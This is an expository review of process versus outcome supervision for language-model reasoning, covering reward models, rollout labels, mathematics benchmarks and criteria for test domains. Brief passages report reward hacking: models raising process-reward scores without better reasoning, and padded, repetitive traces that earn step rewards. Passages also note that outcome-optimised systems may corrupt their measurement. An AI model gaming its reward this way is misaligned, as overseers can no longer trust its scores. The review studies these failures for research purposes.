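# Choosing task domains for testing process-based training of AI reasoning

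## Training on reasoning steps, and what a test domain has to provide

Process-based training rewards a language model for the quality of its reasoning steps and not only for its final answer. A model usually writes out intermediate steps before it answers a hard question, and this written sequence is its *trace*. Trainers can ignore the trace and reward the model whenever the answer is right, or they can score each step and reward the good ones. Researchers have tried scoring steps in school mathematics, formal proofs, games, computer programs, medical evidence and a few other domains, and the results have depended a good deal on the domain.

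Much of the vocabulary comes from two papers on mathematics, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023). *Outcome supervision* means training a model, or selecting among its outputs, using a score for the final result alone, while *process supervision* uses scores for the intermediate steps.

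In both cases a second model often supplies the scores. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns to predict whether a whole solution reaches the right result. A *process reward model* (PRM) learns to score each step. Because a PRM gives one score per step, ranking whole solutions requires combining the scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. A ten-step solution that scores 0.95 on every step gets about 0.60 overall.

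The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-N selection*, which means sampling N solutions to a problem, scoring them all, and keeping the one with the highest score. The generating model does not change. Lightman and colleagues used reward models only for selection and left reinforcement learning for later, so a good result in their setting means a better selector, not necessarily a better reasoner.

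Reinforcement learning does change the model. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each solution receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average solutions more likely and below-average ones less likely. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) reports a GRPO run that gave +1 for an exactly correct final answer and −1 for anything else. With that reward, if three of four solutions are right, the adjusted reward is +0.58 for each right solution and −1.73 for the wrong one. If all four are right, every adjusted reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO works with any source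 of reward, so a trainer can replace the final-answer check with step scores.

### A wrong trace with a right answer

A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens and 4 loose pens, which makes 40 pens in total. Suppose a model is asked for the total and writes 3 × 12 = 38, then 38 + 4 = 40.

The first equation is false (it should give 36), and so is the second (it should give 42). The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer is right. Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks. Process supervision gives step 1 a zero and records it as the first error. A solution with a right final answer and at least one wrong step is a *false positive solution*. These solutions are the clearest case in which the two kinds of supervision disagree.

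A third kind of score is how often a model reaches 40 when it continues the trace many times from a given point. The counts below are invented but plausible.

| Point in the trace | Is the new equation true? | Continuations that reach 40, out of 8 | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any step | – | 8 | – |
| After "3 × 12 = 38" | No | 2 | −0.75 |
| After "38 + 4 = 40" | No | 8 | +0.75 |

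After the first step, most continuations add 4 to 38 and answer 42, while two correct the error. After the second step, all that remains is to report 40, so every continuation succeeds and the second false equation gets a perfect score.

### Where step scores come from

Whatever scores a step is a *step checker*, and there are four main sorts.

People can label the steps. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for ambiguous cases such as a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators only for the first "major mistake", which they defined as a step that contains false information or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Labels commonly stop at the first error because the correctness of later steps becomes hard to define, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues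 (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. If the pens trace had gone on to 38 + 4 = 42, for example, it would be unclear whether to mark that step right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first error to make process and outcome supervision easier to compare. With such labels, both provide the same information about a fully correct solution, and process supervision adds only the location of the mistake in a wrong one.

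Human labels are expensive, so many researchers use *rollout estimates*, the counts in the table above. If M of N continuations from a step reach the right answer, the estimate is M/N. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes a soft label, which is this fraction, from a hard label, which is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds. The incorrect step "3 × 12 = 38" has a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1, so a PRM trained on hard labels would learn that it is correct. Small samples also add noise. With eight continuations and a true success rate of one half, the standard error is about 0.18, so counts of three and five are barely evidence of a difference. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) tries to correct for this noise by treating M as an observed count instead of treating M/N as the true probability.

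A *model judge* is a language model prompted to judge whether a step is correct. The paper *FAPO* (2025) contains two such prompts. One is for a single true-or-false verdict on a whole solution, and the other is for the index of the earliest paragraph with an error, or −1 if there is none. Both include the reference answer. The prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) sets a stricter standard than truth. Under it, a solution with a correct answer can still be flawed, and the listed flaws include guessing and skipped steps as well as errors of logic and arithmetic. Model judges are cheap and flexible, but they are not guaranteed to be right. In the work that led to the +1/−1 run described above, a model judge that gave partial credit for early steps was tried first and dropped because the binary reward worked better, though this was only one run on a 4-billion-parameter model.

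Finally, an *exact checker* is a program whose label for a step is correct by construction, given the rules of the domain. For the pens trace, a calculator is enough. For harder material, *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes work that uses formal verification tools such as Z3 and Isabelle to label steps without human effort. These checkers test only whether a step follows the rules, so they can accept a step that doesn't help solve the problem. A calculator accepts 12 + 4 = 16, but this is a bad start on the pens problem because a model that writes it may well go on to multiply 16 by 3.

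That last case separates two properties that the literature often conflates. A step can be *valid*, meaning true or properly derived from what came before, and it can be *promising*, meaning likely to lead to the right answer. The step 12 + 4 = 16 is valid but not very promising, while 38 + 4 = 40 is invalid but, by the rollout count, as promising as a step can be. Rollout estimates measure only how promising a step is for the model that writes the continuations, and *SCAN* (2025) traces much of the noise in these labels to that model's own mistakes. Exact checkers measure validity. Human annotators may measure either or both, depending on their instructions, and the "major mistake" criterion of Uesato and colleagues combines the two. Gadetsky and colleagues point out that the literature uses "process reward model" in both senses, so two papers that report results for PRMs may have trained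 models to predict different things. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains on both properties and keeps their labels separate.

### The case for supervising process where nobody knows the outcome

Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, argued for process supervision in a 2022 essay titled *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Its definition is wider than the one above. For Ought, a process-based system is one that people build out of steps they can understand, with direct supervision of each step, while an outcome-based system is one they optimise end to end for results. Its example is somebody who wants to know whether iron supplements would help. A reasonable process is to pin down the question, search for papers, ask of each paper whether it studied similar people, whether it was a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of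 trials, and whether the risk of bias is tolerable, and then to summarise whatever survives. A supervisor can check every one of these steps without ever learning whether the iron helped. (Ought later took the same approach to clinical trials.)

Part of the argument for process-based training is that it could help with tasks such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, where outcome data is expensive or even impossible to get. The outcome of a thirty-year forecast, for example, arrives too late to use as a training label. The other part is safety. A system optimised for a measured outcome has an incentive to raise the measurement by any available means, and for a capable enough system the easiest may be to corrupt the measurement. That incentive is weaker if supervisors judge each step by whether it is a sensible thing to do.

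Ought concedes that end-to-end training could almost always do better by any single metric. A commenter on the essay asked why the people who maintain a process-based system would keep its parts separate, since they would be under strong pressure to optimise the whole system for the metric. One reply was that a system optimised on outcomes alone may misbehave on unfamiliar inputs, and that maintainers have their own reasons to worry about this. That seems right, and it is a reason for some caution about outcome training, but it doesn't guarantee that process-based designs will win.

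Ought intends process supervision for tasks where nobody knows which final results are right, but an experimenter needs to know this to tell whether the method worked. Ought concedes that outcome supervision should be strongest where the results are known, so the experiments take place under conditions that favor outcome supervision.

The natural way around this is to choose a domain with known answers, keep them out of the process-supervised training, and use them only to score the result. The domain then stands in for one without answers. How closely it resembles such a domain is a judgement that results inside it cannot settle. Lightman and colleagues noted that most problems in MATH, the set of competition problems they used, have answers that are easy to check, but they expected this to stop being true in more complex domains.

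### When outcomes are enough, in theory

If the answers are available for training, step scores may not add anything. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

Their setting is as follows. A *policy* (here, the model seen as a rule for choosing the next step) takes H steps, and H is the *horizon*. Every step has a reward, and the outcome score is the sum of these rewards. Under process supervision the learner sees each step's reward, and under outcome supervision it sees only the total. The proof turns the second kind of data into the first. The learner looks for a step-reward function whose sum over each recorded trace comes as close as possible, by least squares, to the observed total, and then uses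 the fitted values as if somebody had labelled the steps. Write J(π) for the true expected total reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) for the total that the fitted rewards predict. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant,

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of recorded traces and |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. C is the *concentrability*, the largest ratio between how often π takes a given step in a given situation and how often the policy that collected the data did so. To hold the error bound fixed, n has to grow with the cube of H, so doubling the length of the traces requires eight times as much data if C stays the same. This growth is polynomial, whereas older analyses use ratios between the probabilities of whole traces, which can grow exponentially with length.

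The result is a little surprising, because fitted rewards can be wrong at two steps in opposite directions and still add up to the right total. The proof addresses this with intermediate states that many traces share. When those traces have different beginnings and endings, the errors cannot cancel in all of them.

The theorem has four conditions. A fixed policy must have collected the data beforehand, and it must have visited, often enough, whatever the new policy will do. The true step reward must belong to a known class of functions, and the outcome must be the sum of the step rewards. Language-model traces strain at least two of these conditions. If each token counts as a step, the "state" is the whole text so far, so two traces that differ in one early word never share a state after that word. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss DPO, an algorithm that trains on pairs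 of preferred and rejected answers. They note that at the level of tokens, C essentially reduces to the ratio for whole traces, which can become very large.

The sum is also a poor model of a valid argument, which needs *all* its steps to be correct. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) gives the example of a 100-step process with 99% accuracy at each step, which gets 99 steps right on average but has only about a 37% chance of getting all 100 right. Emadi also proves that if later steps blur the difference between good and bad earlier ones, the evidence a final outcome provides about an early step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps in between, and beyond some distance only intermediate checks will work. Jia and colleagues' theorem supports the opposite conclusion, but the two results are compatible because concentrability in Emadi's setting grows exponentially with the horizon.

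*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same authors, studies a learner that gathers its own data as it goes. It again finds that step and outcome rewards are nearly equivalent under a condition related to concentrability. But it also shows that learning from outcomes alone can be much harder even when traces are short. In one family of two-step problems, a learner with step rewards needs a number of attempts that grows roughly with the square of the problem's dimension d, while a learner with only outcome rewards needs exponentially many in d.

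None of these results guarantees valid reasoning. The theorem of Jia and colleagues is about achieving a high total reward, and if the total is a check on the final answer, the pens trace earns all of it. The same paper shows that rewarding each step by the *change* it makes in the rollout success rate (the last column of the table) leads to the same best policy as rewarding the outcome. Rewarding the success rate itself lacks this guarantee and can favour a worse policy. In the pens trace, the changes are −0.75 and +0.75, which sum to zero. A sound trace through 36 and 40 would score zero on both steps, for the same total. Rollout rewards of this kind may well speed up learning, but they cannot teach a model to prefer the sound trace, because all their information comes from final answers.

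In some circumstances, outcome training should also produce step-level knowledge without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that writes out its thinking and then predicts an outcome. It shows that accurate predictions require the thinking to carry information about which steps are correct, provided that the outcome depends tightly on the steps and the input offers no shortcut to the outcome. The argument fails if either condition is not met.

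If traces are short, data is plentiful and correct answers depend closely on correct steps, process and outcome supervision should perform about equally well, even if one is better in other domains. A tie in such a domain is therefore weak evidence against process supervision. A useful test domain needs to allow the methods to differ, either in how often the final answer is right or in how often right answers rest on sound steps.

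### Seven properties of a test domain

The most basic requirement is that the trace break into *separable steps*, each of which can receive its own verdict. Lightman and colleagues trained their generator to put each step on a new line, mainly so they could tell the steps apart. Some work is harder to divide. Emadi gives the example of a proof step that is valid in context but looks irregular, so a checker who saw it alone would reject it.

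The steps should also be *checkable without the final answer*. A rollout estimate does not meet this requirement, because it consists of comparisons with that answer. Uesato and colleagues' annotators could see the reference solution, and *FAPO* includes the reference answer in its judge prompts. Such checkers may be accurate in the experiment but unreliable in the domains Ought cares about, where there is no reference to consult.

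A test domain has to produce enough *false positive solutions*, or process supervision will have no right answers with unsound reasoning to correct. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested four leading models on 32 mathematics questions and found false positive rates from 4 in 29 for GPT-5-thinking to 12 in 25 for o4-mini. The researchers had picked the questions because a baseline model's correct answers to them were all false positives, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary questions, and newer models have since replaced all four. Too many false positives would handicap an ORM, which learns from final answers, by giving it wrong labels. Lightman and colleagues thought that MATH arguably over-emphasised this problem.

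An *independent measure of success* is one that does not come from the step checker used in training. A model can learn to get higher scores from a PRM without reasoning any better, a failure known as reward hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues found that this happened quickly when they trained models against a PRM built from ground-truth labels. An experimenter who graded such a model with the same PRM would record an improvement. Final answers are the usual independent measure, but they miss false positives, so Uesato and colleagues also had people count the correct answers whose reasoning contained a faulty step.

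*Headroom* is how much current models can still improve. The pens problem has none, and under GRPO with a final-answer reward, a model that always solves it gets no training signal from it. A domain where models nearly always answer correctly may still have plenty of headroom in the reasoning steps, though, because models can reach correct answers through bad reasoning.

*Labelling cost* is the money, time and expertise needed to score reasoning steps. Uesato and colleagues used only one dataset because recruiting annotators who could judge the reasoning was a large up-front expense. They discarded about a fifth of their labels because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous, which left 1,560 annotated solutions to grade-school word problems. Similar labels for medicine or law would require doctors or lawyers.

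The last property is *coverage*, meaning how much of the work that people want to supervise resembles the test domain. (Theorists also use the word for conditions on training data, such as concentrability.) OpenAI said in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) that it was unknown how far its results on MATH would extend beyond mathematics. Coverage is the hardest of the seven properties to measure, and domains with more of it tend to be harder to check exactly. A program can only check steps without error if someone has written down all the rules, and very little of the forecasting, policy and research on Ought's list has such rules.

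## School and competition mathematics with known answers

Much of the research on process supervision has used mathematics problems whose answer is a single number or expression. A program can compare such an answer with a reference using very little computation, and there are plenty of problems. GSM8K has 8,792 grade-school word problems, and MATH has 12,500 problems. The solutions are short and divide naturally into lines. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports that the reference solutions to 89% of the GSM8K test problems have two to five steps, and that the longest has eleven.

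Only the answer has an exact checker, though. A calculator can reject 3 × 12 = 38, but it cannot tell whether the problem called for a multiplication at all. Uesato and colleagues had no reliable program for judging intermediate steps, so they hired annotators, and later work has mostly used people, rollouts or model judges. (Problems that ask for a proof lack even the checkable answer.)

### Two early experiments

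The 2022 experiment on GSM8K compared several ways to train a 70-billion-parameter model. The most outcome-based method gave the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained it on the ones that reached the right answer, for several rounds. The most process-based method trained it to imitate the reference solutions. Imitation counts as process supervision here, even though no steps are scored, because the model learns from every line of a good solution. At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

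The two methods produced similar error rates on final answers. With a majority vote, the outcome-trained model got 23.5% of the test problems wrong and the imitating model 22.3%. With an ORM choosing among the samples, the error rates were 16.6% and 14.8%.

The traces differed much more. Annotators read solutions to 200 problems that each model had answered correctly. The *trace error* is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step. With a majority vote, it was 19.8% for the outcome-trained model and 11.4% for the imitating one. With an ORM, it was 12.4% and 4.4%. One faulty solution concerns a man who uses six face masks a day and needs enough for two days. The solution includes the line "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplies six by two and gets the right answer.

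The paper's headline result, a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, compares an earlier model from other researchers with a model that imitated reference solutions and then trained against an ORM. The fall is therefore not the effect of step labels. The version with a PRM reached 3.8%, which is too close to 3.4% for the difference to mean much. Two raters judged the solutions, and they never both found fault with the same solution from the 3.4% model.

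Surprisingly, an ORM reduces errors in the steps even though it learns only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, so an ORM learns to approximate a PRM. They warned that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

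In a larger 2023 experiment on MATH, Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their models from GPT-4 and collected PRM800K, a public dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Labellers mostly saw solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because such a solution must contain a mistake that the PRM failed to detect. In a separate trial on smaller models, one label on a solution chosen this way was about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

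| | GSM8K experiment (2022) | MATH experiment (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Grade-school word problems | Competition problems |
| Base model | 70 billion parameters | GPT-4, before any training on human feedback |
| Human step labels | 9,856, on 1,560 solutions | About 800,000, on 75,000 solutions |
| Training data for the ORM | 96 solutions per problem | 100 solutions per problem |
| Candidates per test problem | 96 | 1,860 |
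| Test problems | 1,319 | 500 |
| Correct answers, ORM selecting | 85.2% | 72.4% |
| Correct answers, PRM selecting | 85.9% | 78.2% |

On MATH, the process reward model (PRM) was ahead for every number of candidate solutions, and its lead grew as the number rose. More candidates mean more chances of finding a right solution, but also more chances of finding a wrong one that the selector mistakenly picks.

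### Why the results differ

The two experiments differed in the base model, the difficulty of the problems, the amount of labelling and what the researchers measured.

The base model probably matters least. Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with models pretrained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4, and the PRM still did better. A strong model supplied the training labels for these weak models.

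Within MATH, the PRM led in all five difficulty bands, including the easiest, so difficulty may not explain the difference between the datasets. It is still a more plausible explanation, since an ORM should locate errors more easily in short solutions. A better test is to run the same method on both datasets. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) did roughly this in *Math-Shepherd*, using step labels from rollouts instead of people. They concluded that the PRM had a greater advantage on MATH, where it beat the ORM by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points across three generators, compared with 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K.

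But GSM8K had far fewer errors left to remove. The PRM eliminated 9% to 17% of the ORM's errors on GSM8K and only 3% to 7% on MATH, so by this measure it helped more on the easier dataset. This comparison is also imperfect, because all 256 candidates may have been wrong on some MATH problems, leaving no correct answer to select. The reward models for the two datasets also had different base models. The evidence that harder problems favour PRMs is therefore weaker than it looks.

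The amount of labelling is a better-supported explanation for the conflict. The 2022 PRM learned from 1,560 labelled solutions, while the ORM learned from about 680,000, with 96 samples for each of about 7,100 problems. The PRM also started from the ORM's parameters, so it was in effect an ORM with a little added step supervision. Under those conditions, a tie is a fairly good result for step labels. Lightman and colleagues give much the same explanation, since in their data a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. When they trained small reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels, process supervision did better at every dataset size they tried, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

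In that experiment, step labels helped both by rejecting lucky answers and by locating mistakes. One group of small models received a single label per solution, which was positive only if the large PRM accepted every step. These models did better than the ones trained on final-answer checks, because their labels excluded many false positive solutions, but worse than the models that also learned where the first error was.

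Finally, the papers measured different things. Lightman and colleagues graded the selected solutions by final answer alone, so there is no trace error for MATH to compare with the GSM8K figures. The only comparison both papers make is between a PRM and an ORM as selectors for the same generator. On GSM8K, final-answer error was 14.1% with the PRM and 14.8% with the ORM, a difference of about nine problems. The 2022 paper can fairly be read as evidence that process supervision makes no difference to final answers, but it is often cited as evidence that process supervision makes no difference at all.

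### Step labels without labellers

*Math-Shepherd* aimed to avoid the extensive human work that PRM800K required. For each training problem, Wang, Li and colleagues sampled 15 solutions from each of two models. A third model, LLemma-7B, continued every solution eight times from the end of each step. Each step got a hard label, which was positive if any of its continuations reached the known answer. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH.

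Math-Shepherd used the resulting PRM for training as well as selection. It trained models with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO was derived, and gave a reward at the end of each step. Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with only an ORM's score at the end of the solution reached 81.8% and 31.3%. The rollouts added no information beyond the final answers, so they must have helped by spreading that information over the steps.

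Rollout labels can reject correct steps and accept wrong ones. Suppose a step gets a positive label if at least one of eight continuations reaches the known answer. If the step is correct but the problem is so hard that the model finishes it only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, and the step gets a negative label. If the step is wrong but the model corrects the error 10% of the time, at least one continuation succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57, and the step gets a positive label.

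False positive solutions are the worst case. As in the pens example, continuations from a wrong step can still reach the right answer, so all the steps are likely to get positive labels, which train the PRM to score the solution as sound.

Raising the number of continuations would reduce the random error but not this error. A stricter threshold doesn't help either. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried requiring two, three or more successes out of eight before a step counted as correct, and the PRMs got worse as the threshold rose. A stricter threshold presumably rejects more of the correct steps on hard problems, which were already more likely to be rejected.

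### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions that people have already checked for mistakes. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, and twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families generated the solutions. A checker must give the position of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none.

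The score combines two accuracies. If *a* is the share of faulty solutions in which the checker finds the right step, and *b* is the share of sound solutions that it accepts, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A checker that accepts everything has *b* = 1 and *a* = 0, and scores zero. So does one that always objects.

The task was hard even for annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics, who hesitated so much that the researchers eventually gave them reference solutions. A solution stayed in the benchmark only if three annotators out of at most five agreed on the verdict, which excluded about 30% of the solutions. The first three annotators had agreed on less than half of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that were kept.

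The labels also give the best-known estimates of how often solutions with correct final answers contain a wrong step. The rate was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. In Omni-MATH, the hardest set, 241 of the 500 solutions with correct answers had sound reasoning.

These rates are for open models from 2024, and newer models may do better. The standard was also strict, since a missing condition or justification counted as an error. Still, the rates rose with difficulty for all the models that wrote solutions, which undermines the assumption Uesato and colleagues made about mathematics. Wrong steps seldom lead to right answers in grade-school problems, but they often do in olympiad problems, perhaps because a solver can guess a pattern from small cases without proving it. We therefore have less reason to expect an ORM trained on olympiad problems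 to learn to judge steps as a PRM does without being trained to.

Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ProcessBench at Alibaba, used that benchmark to compare sources of step labels. They trained process reward models (PRMs) on labels from rollouts, from a model judge and from people, then tested each PRM on selecting the best of eight solutions and on finding errors in ProcessBench solutions.

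| Selector or checker | Correct answers, best of 8 (mean of 7 test sets) | ProcessBench F1 (mean of 4 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2% | – |
| PRM, 860,000 samples labelled by rollouts | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| PRM, the same samples labelled by a model judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| PRM, 264,000 samples labelled by people (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (an ORM) | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% | 78.3 |

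The three PRMs trained on different labels rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Human labels gave the worst selector and by far the best finder of errors, with less than a third of the data. The differences in the first column are small, and all three PRMs did worse than a simple majority vote, but the differences in the second column are large. The contrast is even clearer for the two 72-billion-parameter models at the bottom, which are nearly equal as selectors, while the PRM scores twice as high at finding errors.

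This is because best-of-N selection counts only right answers. A PRM that rejects a right answer because of a faulty derivation has worked correctly, but its score drops if it then picks a solution with a wrong answer. Researchers who tune a PRM for best-of-N scores will therefore tend to produce an ORM. In four of the public PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, more than 40% of solutions got their lowest step score on the final step, where the answer usually is. This is a problem for the experiments above, because both Lightman and colleagues and Wang, Li and colleagues judged their PRMs by best-of-N selection.

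Both kinds of rollout error appear in the results. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on 860,000 rollout-labelled samples accepted only 54.4% of the sound solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels accepted 86.3%. One would expect this if many correct steps in hard problems had negative labels. Solutions with right answers but wrong steps revealed the opposite error, in which wrong steps are labelled correct. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on the *Math-Shepherd* data and on PRM800K, then tested both versions on the 259 such solutions in Omni-MATH. The version trained on *Math-Shepherd* data found the error in 1.2% of them, and the version trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%.

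The Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models were trained only on samples where the rollouts and a model judge agreed on where the first error was. In a trial, this filter discarded about 60% of the data, and the process reward model (PRM) trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The larger released model finds the error in 64.5% of the Omni-MATH false positives, which is a big improvement, but it still misses more than a third.

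Prompted models had outperformed all of the trained PRMs by the time that paper appeared. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, had a mean F1 of 87.9 and an F1 of 82.4 on Omni-MATH. General models have improved a great deal since then, so ProcessBench probably has little room left to distinguish between the best model judges.

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor in which a checker must judge whether a solution's answer and derivation are both correct. Wang, Guo and colleagues started from more than 7 million university-level problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and other subjects. They kept only solutions on which one checker, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, gave inconsistent verdicts over eight attempts, and 18 experts labelled the 2,530 that remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, was correct 88.6% of the time.

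Checkers were again weak at catching solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed derivation. GPT-OSS-120B caught 45.9% of these, the highest rate among the eight open checkers whose results on this subset the paper lists. It should catch more in ordinary use, because the benchmark consists of cases that this model found confusing. *PRIME* also requires only a verdict on the whole solution, so a checker can pass without knowing where the mistake is.

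### Rewarding sound reasoning during training

Most of the results so far use reward models to select or critique solutions. Wang, Guo and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B to train two base models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In the baseline, a solution earned a reward if GPT-OSS-120B judged its final answer correct. In the "process-aware" version, GPT-OSS-120B also had to judge the derivation sound for the solution to earn a reward.

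The process-aware reward raised the average score over seven test sets from 37.12% to 41.70% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 43.15% to 47.07% for Qwen3-14B-Base. The gains were largest on hard competition problems. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 21.0% to 29.6%. The tests are scored on final answers without the training checker, so they measure improvement independently of it.

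The one bad result was on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from many disciplines, where the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. This may be an accident of one run, since the smaller model improved on the same set, but the drop of nearly ten points is larger than any of the gains.

By the definitions used here, the process-aware reward is only partly process supervision. It scores the whole trace once, so the model doesn't learn which step was wrong. Lightman and colleagues used nearly the same signal when their large PRM gave small models one label per solution, and they called it *outcome* supervision. In their experiment, it worked better than final-answer checks but worse than step labels. Like the improvement over final-answer checks, the gain in *PRIME* probably came from rewarding fewer lucky answers. Rewards for individual steps might have added more, but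 the *PRIME* experiment didn't include them.

The checker also had to be good. When the much smaller Qwen3-8B judged both answer and derivation, the two trained models averaged 37.2% and 42.1%. Models trained with GPT-OSS-120B judging answers alone had done about as well or better. Wang, Guo and colleagues report a strong linear relation between a checker's accuracy on their benchmark and the average score of the model it trains (R² above 0.92). But this result is based on five checkers, and those that judge derivations better may also judge answers better.

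Palandye and colleagues compared rewards for steps, rewards for answers and mixtures of the two on GSM8K. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with GRPO. A program compared each intermediate calculation with those in the reference solution. The process reward was the fraction of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

| Reward | Correct answers (1,319 problems) | Valid traces (45 problems) |
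|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 90% answer, 10% steps | 49.3% | – |
| 50% answer, 50% steps | 57.4% | – |
| 10% answer, 90% steps | 61.1% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |

Rewarding only the steps produced the most right answers but the fewest valid traces. The paper's abstract claims that these traces were more valid than those from the answer reward, but its own results contradict this. The traces were also far too long, often repeating steps or digressing before returning to the right calculation. This looks like mild reward hacking. The program compared only the numbers, so a model could earn rewards for matching calculations whether or not they followed from one another. Adding a small reward for the answer seems to have been enough to reduce these problems somewhat.

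Each figure comes from a single training run, and 22% of 45 traces is only ten traces, so the exact numbers are unreliable. The untrained model also had to answer without reasoning steps in the accuracy test, which exaggerates the effect of all the rewards. The "steps only" reward included some outcome information, because the last calculation in a GSM8K reference solution usually gives the final answer. Even so, the experiment is a useful warning that process supervision with a crude step checker can improve the answers and damage the reasoning, the reverse of what the GSM8K experiment of 2022 found.

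### Contamination and headroom

MATH and GSM8K have been public for years, and models may have seen the test problems, or discussions of them, during pretraining. Lightman and colleagues removed matching text from their mathematical training data but could not rule out rephrased copies. They argued that any leakage should help all methods alike and so not affect the comparison. That may not quite hold, because a model that remembers an answer can attach it to a bad derivation, and these false positives hurt an ORM more than a PRM.

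The better evidence in *Let's Verify Step by Step* comes from 234 questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, taken from exams released after the pretraining data was compiled. The process reward model selected a right answer for 72.9% of them and the outcome reward model for 63.8%, so the process model's advantage on the MATH benchmark was not due to leaked problems.

Training on PRM800K can contaminate evaluation on MATH, because Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into the training set to get more data. They kept the other 500 for evaluation, and these are now a standard test set called MATH500. Anyone who trains on PRM800K has to avoid evaluating on the 4,500 moved problems, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) does by using MATH500. *ProcessBench* is riskier because its MATH problems come from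 the original test set. Training a PRM on PRM800K may expose it to some of them with different solutions, and removing duplicate traces would not remove the duplicate problems. This overlap can't explain the advantage of human labels in the comparison of label sources, because the advantage was just as clear on the two olympiad sets, which are not in PRM800K.

Limited headroom is now the more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and measured how often the majority vote was right and how often at least one of the eight solutions was right. The difference is the most that a perfect method of selecting a solution could gain over majority voting. It was 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K (96.7% to 98.1%), 4.9 on MATH (87.1% to 92.0%) and 15.2 on OlympiadBench (44.4% to 59.6%). A new selection method could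 therefore be much better than an old one and score only slightly higher on GSM8K.

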